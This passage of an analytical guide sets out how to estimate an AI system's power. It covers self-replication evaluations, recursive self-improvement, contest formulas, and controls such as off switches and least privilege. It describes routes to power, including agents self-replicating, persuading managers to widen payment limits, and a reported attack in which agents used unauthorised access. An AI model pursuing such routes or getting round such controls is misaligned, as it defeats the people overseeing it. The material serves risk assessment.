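| Strategy against people | Not rated | No suitable test | None |
| Hacking | Completes the whole simulated attack in 7 to 65 per cent of attempts | Claude Mythos Preview, no active defenders, no measured human baseline | Medium |
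| Persuasion | 3 to 6 points more effective than elite debaters | Text chats of about 14 minutes with strangers | High |
| Persuasion at human speed | Between 2 points less and 2 points more effective than coached debaters | The same, with short and slow replies | High |
| AI research, engineering | Able to do what two conference papers required | Claude Opus 4.8, six days, $3,000 | Medium |
| AI research, judgement | Below authors of leading conference papers | The same | Medium |
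| Help with laboratory work | A novice is 0.7 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed as one with only the internet | Models from mid-2025, materials supplied | Medium |

The ranges come from the studies' confidence intervals where they gave one. The confidence column is a judgement about what those intervals leave out, such as cheating, small samples and unrealistic conditions. Long software tasks have a numerical range but are rated "low" confidence because METR did not trust its own measurement.

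An AI's advantage depends on what everyone else can do, including with their own AIs, so a rating against one human group is not enough to measure it. Bostrom's standard for a superpower compares an AI with the rest of civilisation combined, of which champion debaters are a tiny part. Suppose one campaign has an AI that out-argues every human canvasser. The campaign may win many votes if no rival has such an AI. Once its rivals rent the same model, it loses that advantage, even though the AI's rating against canvassers is unchanged.

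An assessor should therefore add to each line a second comparison, between the system and the best-equipped rival it would face, including any AI that rival can use. Even equal access to AI may leave some parties more powerful than others. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that when both sides of a contest depend on persuasive AI, the companies that build it could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

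## Combining resources and abilities into one estimate

The £30,000 that the office agent in Leeds could misdirect in a week without help is already a combined estimate. It depends on how many invoices a day the agent can process (58) or may pay (30), the payment limit and the number of working days:

(the smaller of 58 and 30) × £200 × 5 = £30,000

If the manager wrongly approved a larger payment, the assessor would add that amount to the total. The calculation takes the smaller of two items, multiplies it by two other items and then adds one more. The assessor could not use an average of the agent's ratings for speed, money and authority to determine whether the agent could reach £50,000.

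### Four ways to combine items

An assessor can usually choose a rule by asking what would happen if one item doubled and what would happen if it disappeared.

| Rule | Fits when | Example | If one item doubles | If one item disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Either item can do the other's job | Money in two accounts | The result rises by that item's share | The other item remains |
| Product | Each item multiplies the effect of the others | Copies × hours × output per hour | The result doubles | Nothing remains |
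| Weakest item | The route needs the items in fixed proportions | Copies that share one laboratory instrument | The result rises only if that item was the scarce one | Nothing remains |
| Intermediate | One item can partly replace the other | Researchers and experiments | The result rises by an amount that depends on how scarce the item was | It depends on how far the other can replace it |

Many pairs of items need the intermediate rule. A more skilful researcher wastes fewer experiments, for example, so skill can partly make up for a shortage of hardware. But no amount of skill lets a model run without a computer. Economists describe such cases with a formula in which the degree of substitution is adjustable:

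*Y* = (*aR*<sup>*p*</sup> + (1 − *a*)*A*<sup>*p*</sup>)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

*R* is the amount of a resource and *A* is the level of an ability, each as a multiple of its starting value. The weight *a* sets their relative importance, and *p* sets how easily one can replace the other. At *p* = 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the product of *R* to the power *a* and *A* to the power 1 − *a*. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller of *R* and *A*.

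Suppose the weights are equal (*a* = 0.5) and the resource and ability both start at 1, so the result is 1 for every value of *p*. The ability then rises to 100, and after that the resource doubles.

| *p* | Result when ability rises to 100 | Result when the resource then doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 51 |
| Close to 0 | 10 | 14.1 |
| −1 | 1.98 | 3.92 |
| Minus infinity | 1 | 2 |

At *p* = −1, a hundredfold gain in ability almost doubles the result, but raising the ability from 100 to a million would add only another 1 per cent. The resource is now the bottleneck, and doubling it would almost double the result again. A large improvement on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a rise in power until the assessor knows what else the route needs and whether the system has it.

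Assessors rarely know *p*, but they can often measure how strongly a result responds to one input. The *elasticity* of a result is the percentage by which it rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, using ten times as many tokens raised the number of completed steps by up to 59 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.2. At that rate, doubling the token budget would add about 15 per cent. In the example with *p* = −1, when the ability is 100, the elasticity is 0.99 for the resource and 0.01 for the ability, so a trial that raised each slightly in turn would reveal the bottleneck.

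### Weak links in the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this reasoning to AI and economic growth in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They treat the tasks in production as weak links for one another, which means a *p* below zero in the formula above. They find that, task by task, machine productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. According to Markus' Academy's summary of their talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), automation accounts for around half of past growth.

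But their forecast for AI is modest. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites their figures of 4 per cent more output by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable after 2100. He thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists see bottlenecks as a serious constraint.

A simple calculation shows why weak links delay the gains. Suppose that an economy consists of many equally important tasks, that *p* is −1, and that AI makes some of the tasks effectively free. Output then rises by a factor of 1 divided by the share of tasks that remain:

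- With 2 per cent of tasks free, output rises by about 2 per cent.
- With half free, it doubles.
- With 90 per cent free, it rises tenfold.
- With 99 per cent free, it rises a hundredfold.

Most of the gain comes when AI becomes able to do the last few tasks. Two people who agree on this arithmetic can still expect very different futures if one thinks AI will get stuck at 90 per cent of tasks and the other thinks it will soon do all of them.

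However, weak links can make harm easier. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging one link in a chain can be very harmful. For example, someone could misuse an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system. As with the thresholds of domination and catastrophe, an assessor should therefore look for the system's weakest necessary item if the outcome involves building something, and for its strongest dangerous ability if the outcome involves breaking something.

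### A route as a chain of steps

Many routes to power work only if every step succeeds. One that researchers have tested in detail is self-replication, in which a model sets up running copies of itself on other computers. RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, starting a copy on it, and keeping the copy running. Its tasks include buying computing time from a cloud company.

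The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to start copies and keep them running. The institute judged in late 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without anyone noticing. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The institute acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the test.

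A success rate of 60 per cent on separate tasks can correspond to a much lower chance of completing the route. If a route has four steps, each with an independent 60 per cent chance, the chance of completing all four is:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13

With ten independent attempts at the whole route, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − 0.13)<sup>10</sup> = 0.75

An average success rate can also overstate a model's chance of completing the route. A model that always succeeded at two steps and had a 20 per cent chance at each of the other two would also average 60 per cent, but its chance of completing the route would be 4 per cent. For independent steps with a given average, the chance of completing them all is highest when they are equally reliable. Since the institute found that models were much better at the early stages, 13 per cent would be too high for a model with that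 average.

Treating the steps as independent is a strong assumption. Suppose half the settings a system might face are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with a 30 per cent chance. The average is still 60 per cent, but success at one step is now a sign that the setting is easy and that the next step will probably succeed too. Failures may also alert a defender, who stops all further attempts.

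| Assumption | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps and attempts | 13% | 75% |
| The same, but each failure has a 10% chance of alerting the defender | 13% | 55% |
| The same, with a 50% chance | 13% | 23% |
| The same, but the first failure always alerts the defender | 13% | 13% |
| Easy or hard setting, which stays the same for all attempts | 33% | 54% |
| The same, with a 50% chance of alerting the defender after each failure | 33% | 40% |

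Correlation between steps raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because a system that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the others. Repeated attempts help less when their outcomes are correlated, since a system in a hard setting will probably fail every time. An assessor who assumed independence here would underestimate the chance of success in one attempt and overestimate the chance of at least one success in ten.

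A system is also much more likely to complete the route if it can save its progress and retry a failed step instead of starting again. With up to three independent tries at each of the four steps, the chance of completing the route is 77 per cent, slightly more than with ten attempts at the whole route.

Later tests have covered the whole sequence. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that in trials by Palisade Research, the success rate rose from 6 to 81 per cent in a year, although the target computers had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack. If the sequence had consisted of four independent and equally difficult steps, the success rate at each step would have had to rise from about 50 to 95 per cent. Steady progress at each step can look like a sudden jump in overall success, because the full sequence is unlikely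 to succeed until every step is reliable.

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models small enough to run on cheap household devices. Models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

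Home computers lack the memory for a large model but have enough for models of this size. Small models are generally less capable, though, and Zhou and Freeman expect that such copies might take days to double in number. A system that spread this way might gain many copies that were hard to switch off but rated much lower on research and strategy than the models testers usually assess. An estimate should therefore not combine the number of small copies with the abilities of a large model.

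### How items turn into one another

In a chain, the system's resources and abilities are fixed, but a system may use one to obtain another. Such a *conversion* can relieve a bottleneck, so an assessor should look for ways the system could obtain whatever it is short of.

| From | To | How | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Compute | Renting it | Prices, identity checks, shortages |
| Compute | Copies | Running more instances | Memory, long texts, permission to start them |
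| Copies and abilities | Money | Selling work | Quality, number of clients, refunds |
| Money | Physical means | Hiring people or machines | Refusals, delivery times |
| Persuasion | Delegated authority | Getting people to widen permissions | Company rules, second approvers |
| Delegated authority | Money, knowledge | Using accounts and files that it opens | Spending limits, somebody who can overrule the system |
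| Hacking | Knowledge, compute | Getting access without permission | Defences, detection |
| Research | Algorithms | Finding more efficient methods | Experiments, time, shortage of good ideas |

For each conversion on a route, the assessor needs to know the rate, the delay, the largest amount available and whether the conversion uses up what the system started with. Money spent on chips is gone, for example, but a system that teaches a skill to another copy of itself still has the skill.

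A small conversion of ability into resources sometimes has a large effect. If the office agent persuaded the manager just once to raise its payment limit to £500, it would gain lasting authority and could misdirect £75,000 in a week without asking again.

Conversions can also form a loop, as when a system rents compute, uses it to do paid work, and spends the income on more compute. The important number is the return on each unit put in. In the freelance test described earlier, Fable 5 would have earned back about 67 cents per dollar if it had spent its full $150 computing allowance on every project. At that rate, an agent that started with $1,500 and reinvested all its income could attempt about 30 projects instead of 10 before its money ran out.

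If each dollar brought back $1.10, the agent's money would double in a little over seven rounds. That growth would continue only while there were enough clients, so a return above $1 per dollar in the first round does not show that the loop can run indefinitely.

### Whether one superpower can supply the rest

Bostrom claimed that an AI system could convert some narrow skills into the others. He argued that if a system can learn and so become more intelligent, all other intellectual abilities are within its "indirect reach", in the words of a chapter summary, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies - Chapter 6* (2020). The most direct case is the one mentioned earlier, an AI that uses its skill at AI research to give itself the other skills.

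A system that started with a different ability might depend more on people. One that was brilliant only at persuasion might recruit human researchers to improve it, and one that was good only at making money might pay them. In both cases the research would move at human speed, and the researchers would learn a good deal about the system they were building. The system might eventually gain the other abilities, but perhaps years after the first.

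Bostrom's argument also requires a way to estimate power from intelligence. He pointed to the comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity that preceded humanity's great gain in power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. The history of brains is therefore not a reliable guide to how much power a given increase in intelligence brings.

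An assessor can test the claim for a particular system by listing each conversion it would need. If the system rates highly for research, she should ask which abilities its research could improve, how it would measure the improvement, and what compute and data it would use. The same questions apply to AI companies, which already use their models to develop better ones.

### AI improving AI

The case for expecting this loop to become explosive appears in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It concerns AI that can do everything the remote research staff of a leading AI company can do. The argument has these steps:

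1. Soon after such AI exists, a company can run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.
2. They improve AI software, which includes algorithms, training methods, data and scaffolding.
3. Better software makes the automated researchers more capable or more numerous, and they produce further improvements.
4. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so progress speeds up only if the gain in research effort outweighs the growing difficulty.

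To judge the last step, Forethought compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. It estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. If that relationship held, automated research would accelerate even without more hardware, and dramatically better systems might follow within months.

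Forethought acknowledges two major obstacles: a fixed amount of hardware limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. Forethought thinks more efficient algorithms could shorten the experiments and the training, though this assumes the improvements arrive soon enough to help.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the same loop and distinguishes two events that people often confuse. AI research becomes automatable when AI can match human researchers at equal cost. A *self-sustaining acceleration* begins when AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Full automation may not produce such an acceleration if ideas become harder to find or some input runs short.

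The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so one weak connection makes the whole loop weak. For this loop, Cunningham and colleagues arrive at a condition with three factors:

return to research × response of research to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Their rough estimates are:

- *Return to research* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.
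- *Response of capability to algorithms* is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale. At 6.5, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points.
- *Response of research to capability* is the least certain of the three. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, which provides a rough check on the last factor. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which puts the strength of the loop at about 0.6. That is too weak for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high,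 so the loop may be weaker still.

However, the conclusion is sensitive to the other estimates. Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, including the later stages of training, is tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still grew threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1, and the necessary gain would fall to about 7 per cent per point. The next table adds the range from a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. It assumes that all these gains came from the same 16 points.

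| Reported speed-up | Gain per point | Enough if algorithms improve threefold a year? | Enough if they improve tenfold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 9% | No | Yes |
| 2 times | 4% | No | No |
| 1.4 times | 2% | No | No |

Only the highest speed-up together with the faster rate of progress passes the threshold. Even that result may be too favourable, because research effort has probably been growing more than threefold a year recently, which would mean a lower return to effort and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

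The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the last 8 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each point would have added about 19 per cent, enough to pass the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the response is probably rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

A loop with a strength below 1 still makes algorithms improve faster. With a strength of 0.6, they would improve about two and a half times as fast in the long run as without the loop, as long as people kept increasing the other inputs at the same rate. The arithmetic is the same as for the freelance agent's reinvested earnings.

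### What Anthropic's measurements add

Anthropic has published more figures on this loop than most developers have. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the company's findings, reports that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company introduced its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, report that the lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also report that, in a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

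These figures show that AI is doing much more of the work, but not that research is moving eight times as fast. Lines of code measure activity, and AI may write longer programs than people would, or ones people would not have bothered to write. Staff reported a smaller speed-up than the eightfold rise in code, and their estimates may be too high. Code is also only one input to research, so experiments or judgement can still be the bottleneck when coding gets much faster.

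The research decisions test covered single choices, while the shadow evaluations described earlier covered whole projects, which require hundreds of good choices and the ability to notice when an earlier one was wrong. This difference can explain why their results seem to conflict, with agents showing poor judgement in the shadow evaluations and producing two rejected papers.

Another test of whole projects also had weak results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new training technique that would match the gains from one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15 per cent of those gains, even though their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results cover one technique, so they are better evidence that current agents cannot reliably replace researchers than that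 agents never make useful discoveries.

A loop of improvement also needs a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews studies in which systems kept useful changes and, in limited settings, got better at producing further ones. Wen concludes that these studies do not yet show reliably accelerating self-improvement, and names feedback quality as a central constraint. In the shadow evaluations, for example, R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that when automated review tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one. An agent that makes the same mistake when improving itself could keep changes that make it worse.

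### Growth spurts and narrow gains

Even a loop that passes the threshold may soon weaken. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model whose training needs two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each process uses half of the compute, reducing one's share to zero would only double overall efficiency. The formula with *p* = −1 gives the same result. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI began to improve the other process too.

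Experiments could become another bottleneck. A company with millions of copies of an automated researcher could advance quickly on its existing hardware if the copies can replace experiments with more thinking. Otherwise, most of them will be waiting for results. One study tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research, which means estimating *p* for those two inputs, but its results were inconclusive. Much of the disagreement between Forethought and its critics depends on the value of *p*.

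Money may relieve some shortages. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data to help produce even better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower than the one through software alone, because it depends on customers, investors and construction. Local opposition can also interrupt it, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

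A successful loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. Training can reward a program that runs faster because a computer can check the result in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether political advice was good. AI could therefore become far better at optimising algorithms while its strategic judgement improved slowly.

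This weakens Bostrom's claim but does not refute it. Abilities are easiest to improve when they can be tested quickly and reliably, as with mathematics, programming, and perhaps parts of hacking. Strategy against human opponents is much harder to practise. Cunningham and colleagues add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far less experience, and that this method could then extend its gains to other abilities. An assessor should therefore raise her estimates for easily tested abilities first, and raise the others when there is evidence that the gains have carried over.

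### Why one power score misleads

After all this work, an assessor may want to report a single score for a system's power. The score would depend heavily on the rule she chose. Suppose that system X has a resource level of 1 and an ability level of 100, while system Y has 5 of each. With equal weights, the formula gives:

| *p* | System X | System Y | More powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 5 | X |
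| Close to 0 | 10 | 5 | X |
| −1 | 1.98 | 5 | Y |

Both systems are the same in every row. X would be more powerful on a route where ability can replace the resource, and Y would be more powerful on a route that needs both.

The choice of units can also reverse a ranking. If an assessor adds the number of chips to a skill rating out of 10, the number of chips will determine the result, but the skill rating will determine it if she counts data centres instead. Statisticians can put the items on a common scale, but they still have to choose the weights, and no set of weights suits every outcome. For the office agent, payment limits would need a high weight when estimating its power to misdirect money and a weight of zero when estimating its power to disclose staff records.

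An estimate is more useful than a single power score, such as 6 out of 10, if it shows the company what to change. For each outcome, it can list the route, the chance or amount at each step, the current bottleneck and the conversion most likely to relieve it. For misdirecting more than £50,000 from the Leeds account, the bottleneck is the agent's payment limit, and the conversion to watch is persuasion into authority, in which the agent persuades someone to raise that limit. The company could immediately require a second person to approve any increase.

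## Allowing for opponents and for limits on what intelligence can do

What an AI system can achieve with the same resources and abilities depends on its surroundings. If the company in Leeds required a second person to approve any increase in its agent's payment limit, the agent would have less power with the same model, tools and skills, because persuading the manager would no longer be enough to get a higher limit. Test results account for surroundings only partly. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed its simulated attack on a network that nobody was defending.

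### A formula for contests

Economists study lawsuits, elections, wars and other struggles with *contest success functions*, which convert the strengths of the two sides into a chance of winning. A widely used one is:

chance of winning = *P*<sup>*m*</sup> ÷ (*P*<sup>*m*</sup> + *D*<sup>*m*</sup>)

Here *P* is the system's strength on the given route, *D* is the combined strength of whatever opposes it, and *m* measures how reliably the stronger side wins. When *m* is 0, strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time. When *m* is very large, a side with even a slight advantage nearly always wins.

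| System's strength | *m* = 0.5 | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half its opponents' | 41% | 33% | 11% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| Ten times | 76% | 91% | 99.9% |

Only the ratio of *P* to *D* affects the result. If a new model makes both attackers and defenders ten times as strong, neither side gains an advantage.

*P* and *D* need a common unit, such as hours of skilled work, and often no unit suits both sides. If the assessor has records of similar contests, she can estimate *m* from the odds:

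*m* = log(odds of winning) ÷ log(*P*/*D*)

Suppose attackers who put in twice as many hours as the defenders have succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Their odds of success are 4 to 1. The odds equal the ratio of hours raised to the power *m*, so *m* is 2, because 2² = 4. An assessor who has no such records should calculate the chance of success with *m* at 1 and at 3, and report both results.

*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares the ratio formula with one based on the difference between the two sides. Under the ratio formula, 200 soldiers against 100 have the same chance of winning as 2 against 1. Under the difference formula, if a lead of one soldier gives a 67 per cent chance, a lead of 100 makes victory almost certain. The ratio formula also makes a side with any strength certain to beat a side with none, which is unrealistic if the stronger side can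 fail through its own mistakes. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya derive the ratio formula in four different ways, but the derivations do not settle which value of *m* fits a particular bank or laboratory.

### What belongs in *D*

*D* should include everything that could stop the system on a particular route. A bank's fraud department belongs in *D* if the outcome is theft, but not if the outcome is disclosing staff records.

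Institutions often oppose a system just by following their normal procedures. A bank freezes a suspicious account, or a regulator withdraws a licence, whether or not an AI is responsible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they believe that losing its licence was a big part of why the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo. But institutions can be slow, so the assessor should count only those that could act within the period in her scope statement.

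People with physical control of an AI system's hardware can switch it off. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) suggests equipping such machines with a device that cuts the power on a signal and that the computer cannot reach. He adds that only conventional, well-understood programs should control power grids and nuclear weapons.

An off switch is hard to express as an amount of strength, because it stops the system completely if somebody uses it in time and otherwise does nothing. Analysts can better treat it as a series of steps that the defenders have to complete. If the defenders have an 80 per cent chance of completing each of three steps (noticing the problem, agreeing to act and reaching every copy), they will stop the system only 51 per cent of the time. Davis acknowledges that a foolish or malicious person might build a system that controlled its own off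 switch.

Defenders can also use AI, so the attackers' advantage depends on when each side gets it. Suppose attackers and defenders are equally strong until the attackers get a model that makes them four times stronger, and the defenders get it three months later. During those three months, the attackers' chance of success rises from 50 to 80 per cent if *m* is 1, or to 98 per cent if *m* is 3, and it returns to 50 per cent once the defenders have the model.

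The layout of a defence matters too. If defenders divide their strength evenly among four entrances, attackers of equal total strength can concentrate on one entrance and have a fourfold advantage there. Barriers in sequence favour the defenders, because an attacker has to get past all of them.

The engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to make some attacks impossible. In AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he predicts that advanced models will increasingly write software along with mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If a proof rules out a kind of flaw, no attacker, however clever, can exploit that flaw. But the proof covers only what its writers thought to specify, and an attacker can still deceive an employee.

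The defenders' AI may not be reliably on their side. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took part in the Hugging Face attack and also helped METR investigate it. An assessor should give less weight to a defending AI that runs on the same model as the system it guards against.

### Human dominance as evidence

Theorists disagree about how much *P* grows as a system becomes more intelligent. Bostrom argues from human history. In a short 2009 essay, *Superintelligence*, he attributes humanity's dominance to the ingenuity of its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He thinks brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. In his 2014 book of the same name, he compares humanity's possible future with the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves.

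Bostrom's critics reply that people became powerful largely through what they accumulated. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet can alter the planet's climate because of their knowledge, tools and technology. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay based partly on the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, notes that animals as different as parrots, elephants and octopuses have reached similar limits of intelligence. It questions whether humans went far beyond those limits and concludes that data fundamentally limits intelligence.

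These replies weaken Bostrom's inference from brains to power, but they are not very reassuring about AI. A language model learns from a large share of what people have written, so if accumulated knowledge is the source of human power, an AI starts with much of it. At first, though, it lacks the tools, machines and organisations that people have also accumulated.

Human history is also a poor guide to contests against prepared opponents. According to *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom thinks that even human intelligence would probably be enough to colonise space, for an agent that was patient, careful, internally coordinated and unopposed. In the contest formula, such an agent faces a *D* of zero, so it wins at any level of strength. A new AI system would start out among people who own its hardware and could oppose it.

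### Whether speed gives power

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that machines could far exceed human intelligence. Transistors are so much faster than neurons that even a machine needing a thousand sequential transistor operations to do the work of one neuron's firing could think 10,000 times as fast as a person. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics allows, not a forecast.

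They also argue that a strong advantage in only one or two respects may be decisive, because small advantages compound quickly. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had similar brains to the people they conquered. But the conquest of Mexico also depended on many thousands of local allies and on a smallpox epidemic. Winning the allies took some diplomatic skill, but the epidemic weakened the defenders regardless of what the Spanish knew.

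Davis gives little weight to speed. He argues that a slower machine can do everything a machine ten times as fast can do, if people are willing to wait ten times as long. He also questions whether greater intelligence of any kind must bring greater power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a person to a person and a mouse, but Davis suggests that they might be more like an elephant and a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule over them.

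MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (2015) replies that saving time is what makes speed dangerous. Scientists who thought a million times as fast as people would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. MIRI compares them to a person who travels a thousand years into the past with all of today's knowledge and technology. It accepts, however, that a discovery might require a huge particle accelerator, in which case the equipment could limit the AI more than its thinking speed does. The AI would then be easier to monitor.

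MIRI's argument is stronger in a contest, because opponents do not wait for a slow machine to finish. Davis's point holds for uncontested work, such as proving a theorem that nobody else is working on. Current systems are also far from a millionfold speed-up. If people think at 7 tokens a second, a copy that produces 50 tokens a second works at about seven times the pace of human thought.

Davis's other main complaint is that Bostrom makes superintelligence nearly omnipotent, able to outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. MIRI answers that Bostrom never claims this, and that an AI would not need to be all-powerful, just as humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees despite the many limits on human power. The comparison leaves out that humans, unlike chimpanzees, would have built their rival and would run its electricity supply. But eight billion people have never united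 against anything, so *D* should include only the opposition that would probably form in time.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. As they describe it, the usual fear is that capable systems will gain great power and that people will then lose control of them. Many people who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems share human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from gaining great power.

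They propose using methods from other kinds of engineering and from research on AI safety:

- *least privilege*, which gives a system only the access that its task requires;
- monitoring, and circuit breakers that halt operations when a measurement passes a safety threshold;
- actions that people can reverse;
- simpler and more reliable AI systems that oversee the more capable ones.

A follow-up article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a laboratory experiment takes just as long after an AI has rewritten its own code.

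They also doubt that AI will leave people far behind in most tasks that matter. Computers win at chess because speed is so valuable in the game, but in many real tasks the remaining errors come from chance. They therefore predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

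Scott Alexander, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think people have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology does not fix human ability in the sense they mean, because people can forecast better with better data and tools, including AI.

The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues count against part of this view, since the AI beat elite debaters mainly by writing more and faster, in a task quite unlike chess. However, they did not test the prediction itself. Participants gave up nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and those in the donation experiment gave away only part of a £1 bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that even giving a £20 bonus to charity is too small a sacrifice to show that an AI could persuade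 people to do something dangerous.

A bigger difficulty for their argument is that these limits work only while organisations maintain them. They concede that when a person has to approve every action, she often approves them without checking, or her company loses out to a less careful competitor. They also expect organisations to be constantly tempted to let AI do larger tasks from beginning to end. They think market forces will restrain this, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and regulation should help. But a company may not bear the cost of its mistakes, and their essay leaves out military AI, where rivals may have the strongest reasons to remove limits. A system that is good at hacking or persuasion might also loosen its own limits, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they used access nobody had authorised.

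### The capacity to carry out plans

Drexler describes intelligence as a resource that people can apply to many tasks. He thinks its main product will be *implementation capacity*, the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. On this view, *P* depends less on how clever a plan is than on how quickly someone can turn it into working factories, software or defences.

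Drexler expects AI to get round many bottlenecks that now seem fixed. It might divide a large job into parts that suit AI, replace a whole process instead of repairing it, or bypass an organisation that refuses to change. He thinks people could use the same capacity to deploy defensive systems so quickly and widely that attacking would be pointless. Governments would have to verify one another's preparations, but each would have less to fear from its rivals.

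Drexler also thinks people can get these benefits without releasing an AI to pursue goals of its own. Several systems could propose competing plans, and people could choose among them and give other systems limited tasks with fixed budgets. Collusion would be difficult between systems with opposing roles, such as planners and critics.

All this depends on what people choose to build, and Drexler accepts that somebody may develop an AI that acts as a single agent with its own goals. Attackers can also use greater implementation capacity, and they may not need permission from landowners, voters or regulators. The Hugging Face case shows that large numbers of agents can cooperate in ways that nobody intended. It is weaker evidence against Drexler's design, which assigns systems to check one another. His argument gives an assessor reason to include the defenders' capacity to build in *D*, but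 only as much of it as they could use before the contest ended.

### Five limits to check

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei lists five factors that can become the bottleneck when intelligence is plentiful. He rejects both the idea that superhuman intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

| Limit | Example | Can a system work around it over time? |
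|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace | Partly, with quicker kinds of experiment |
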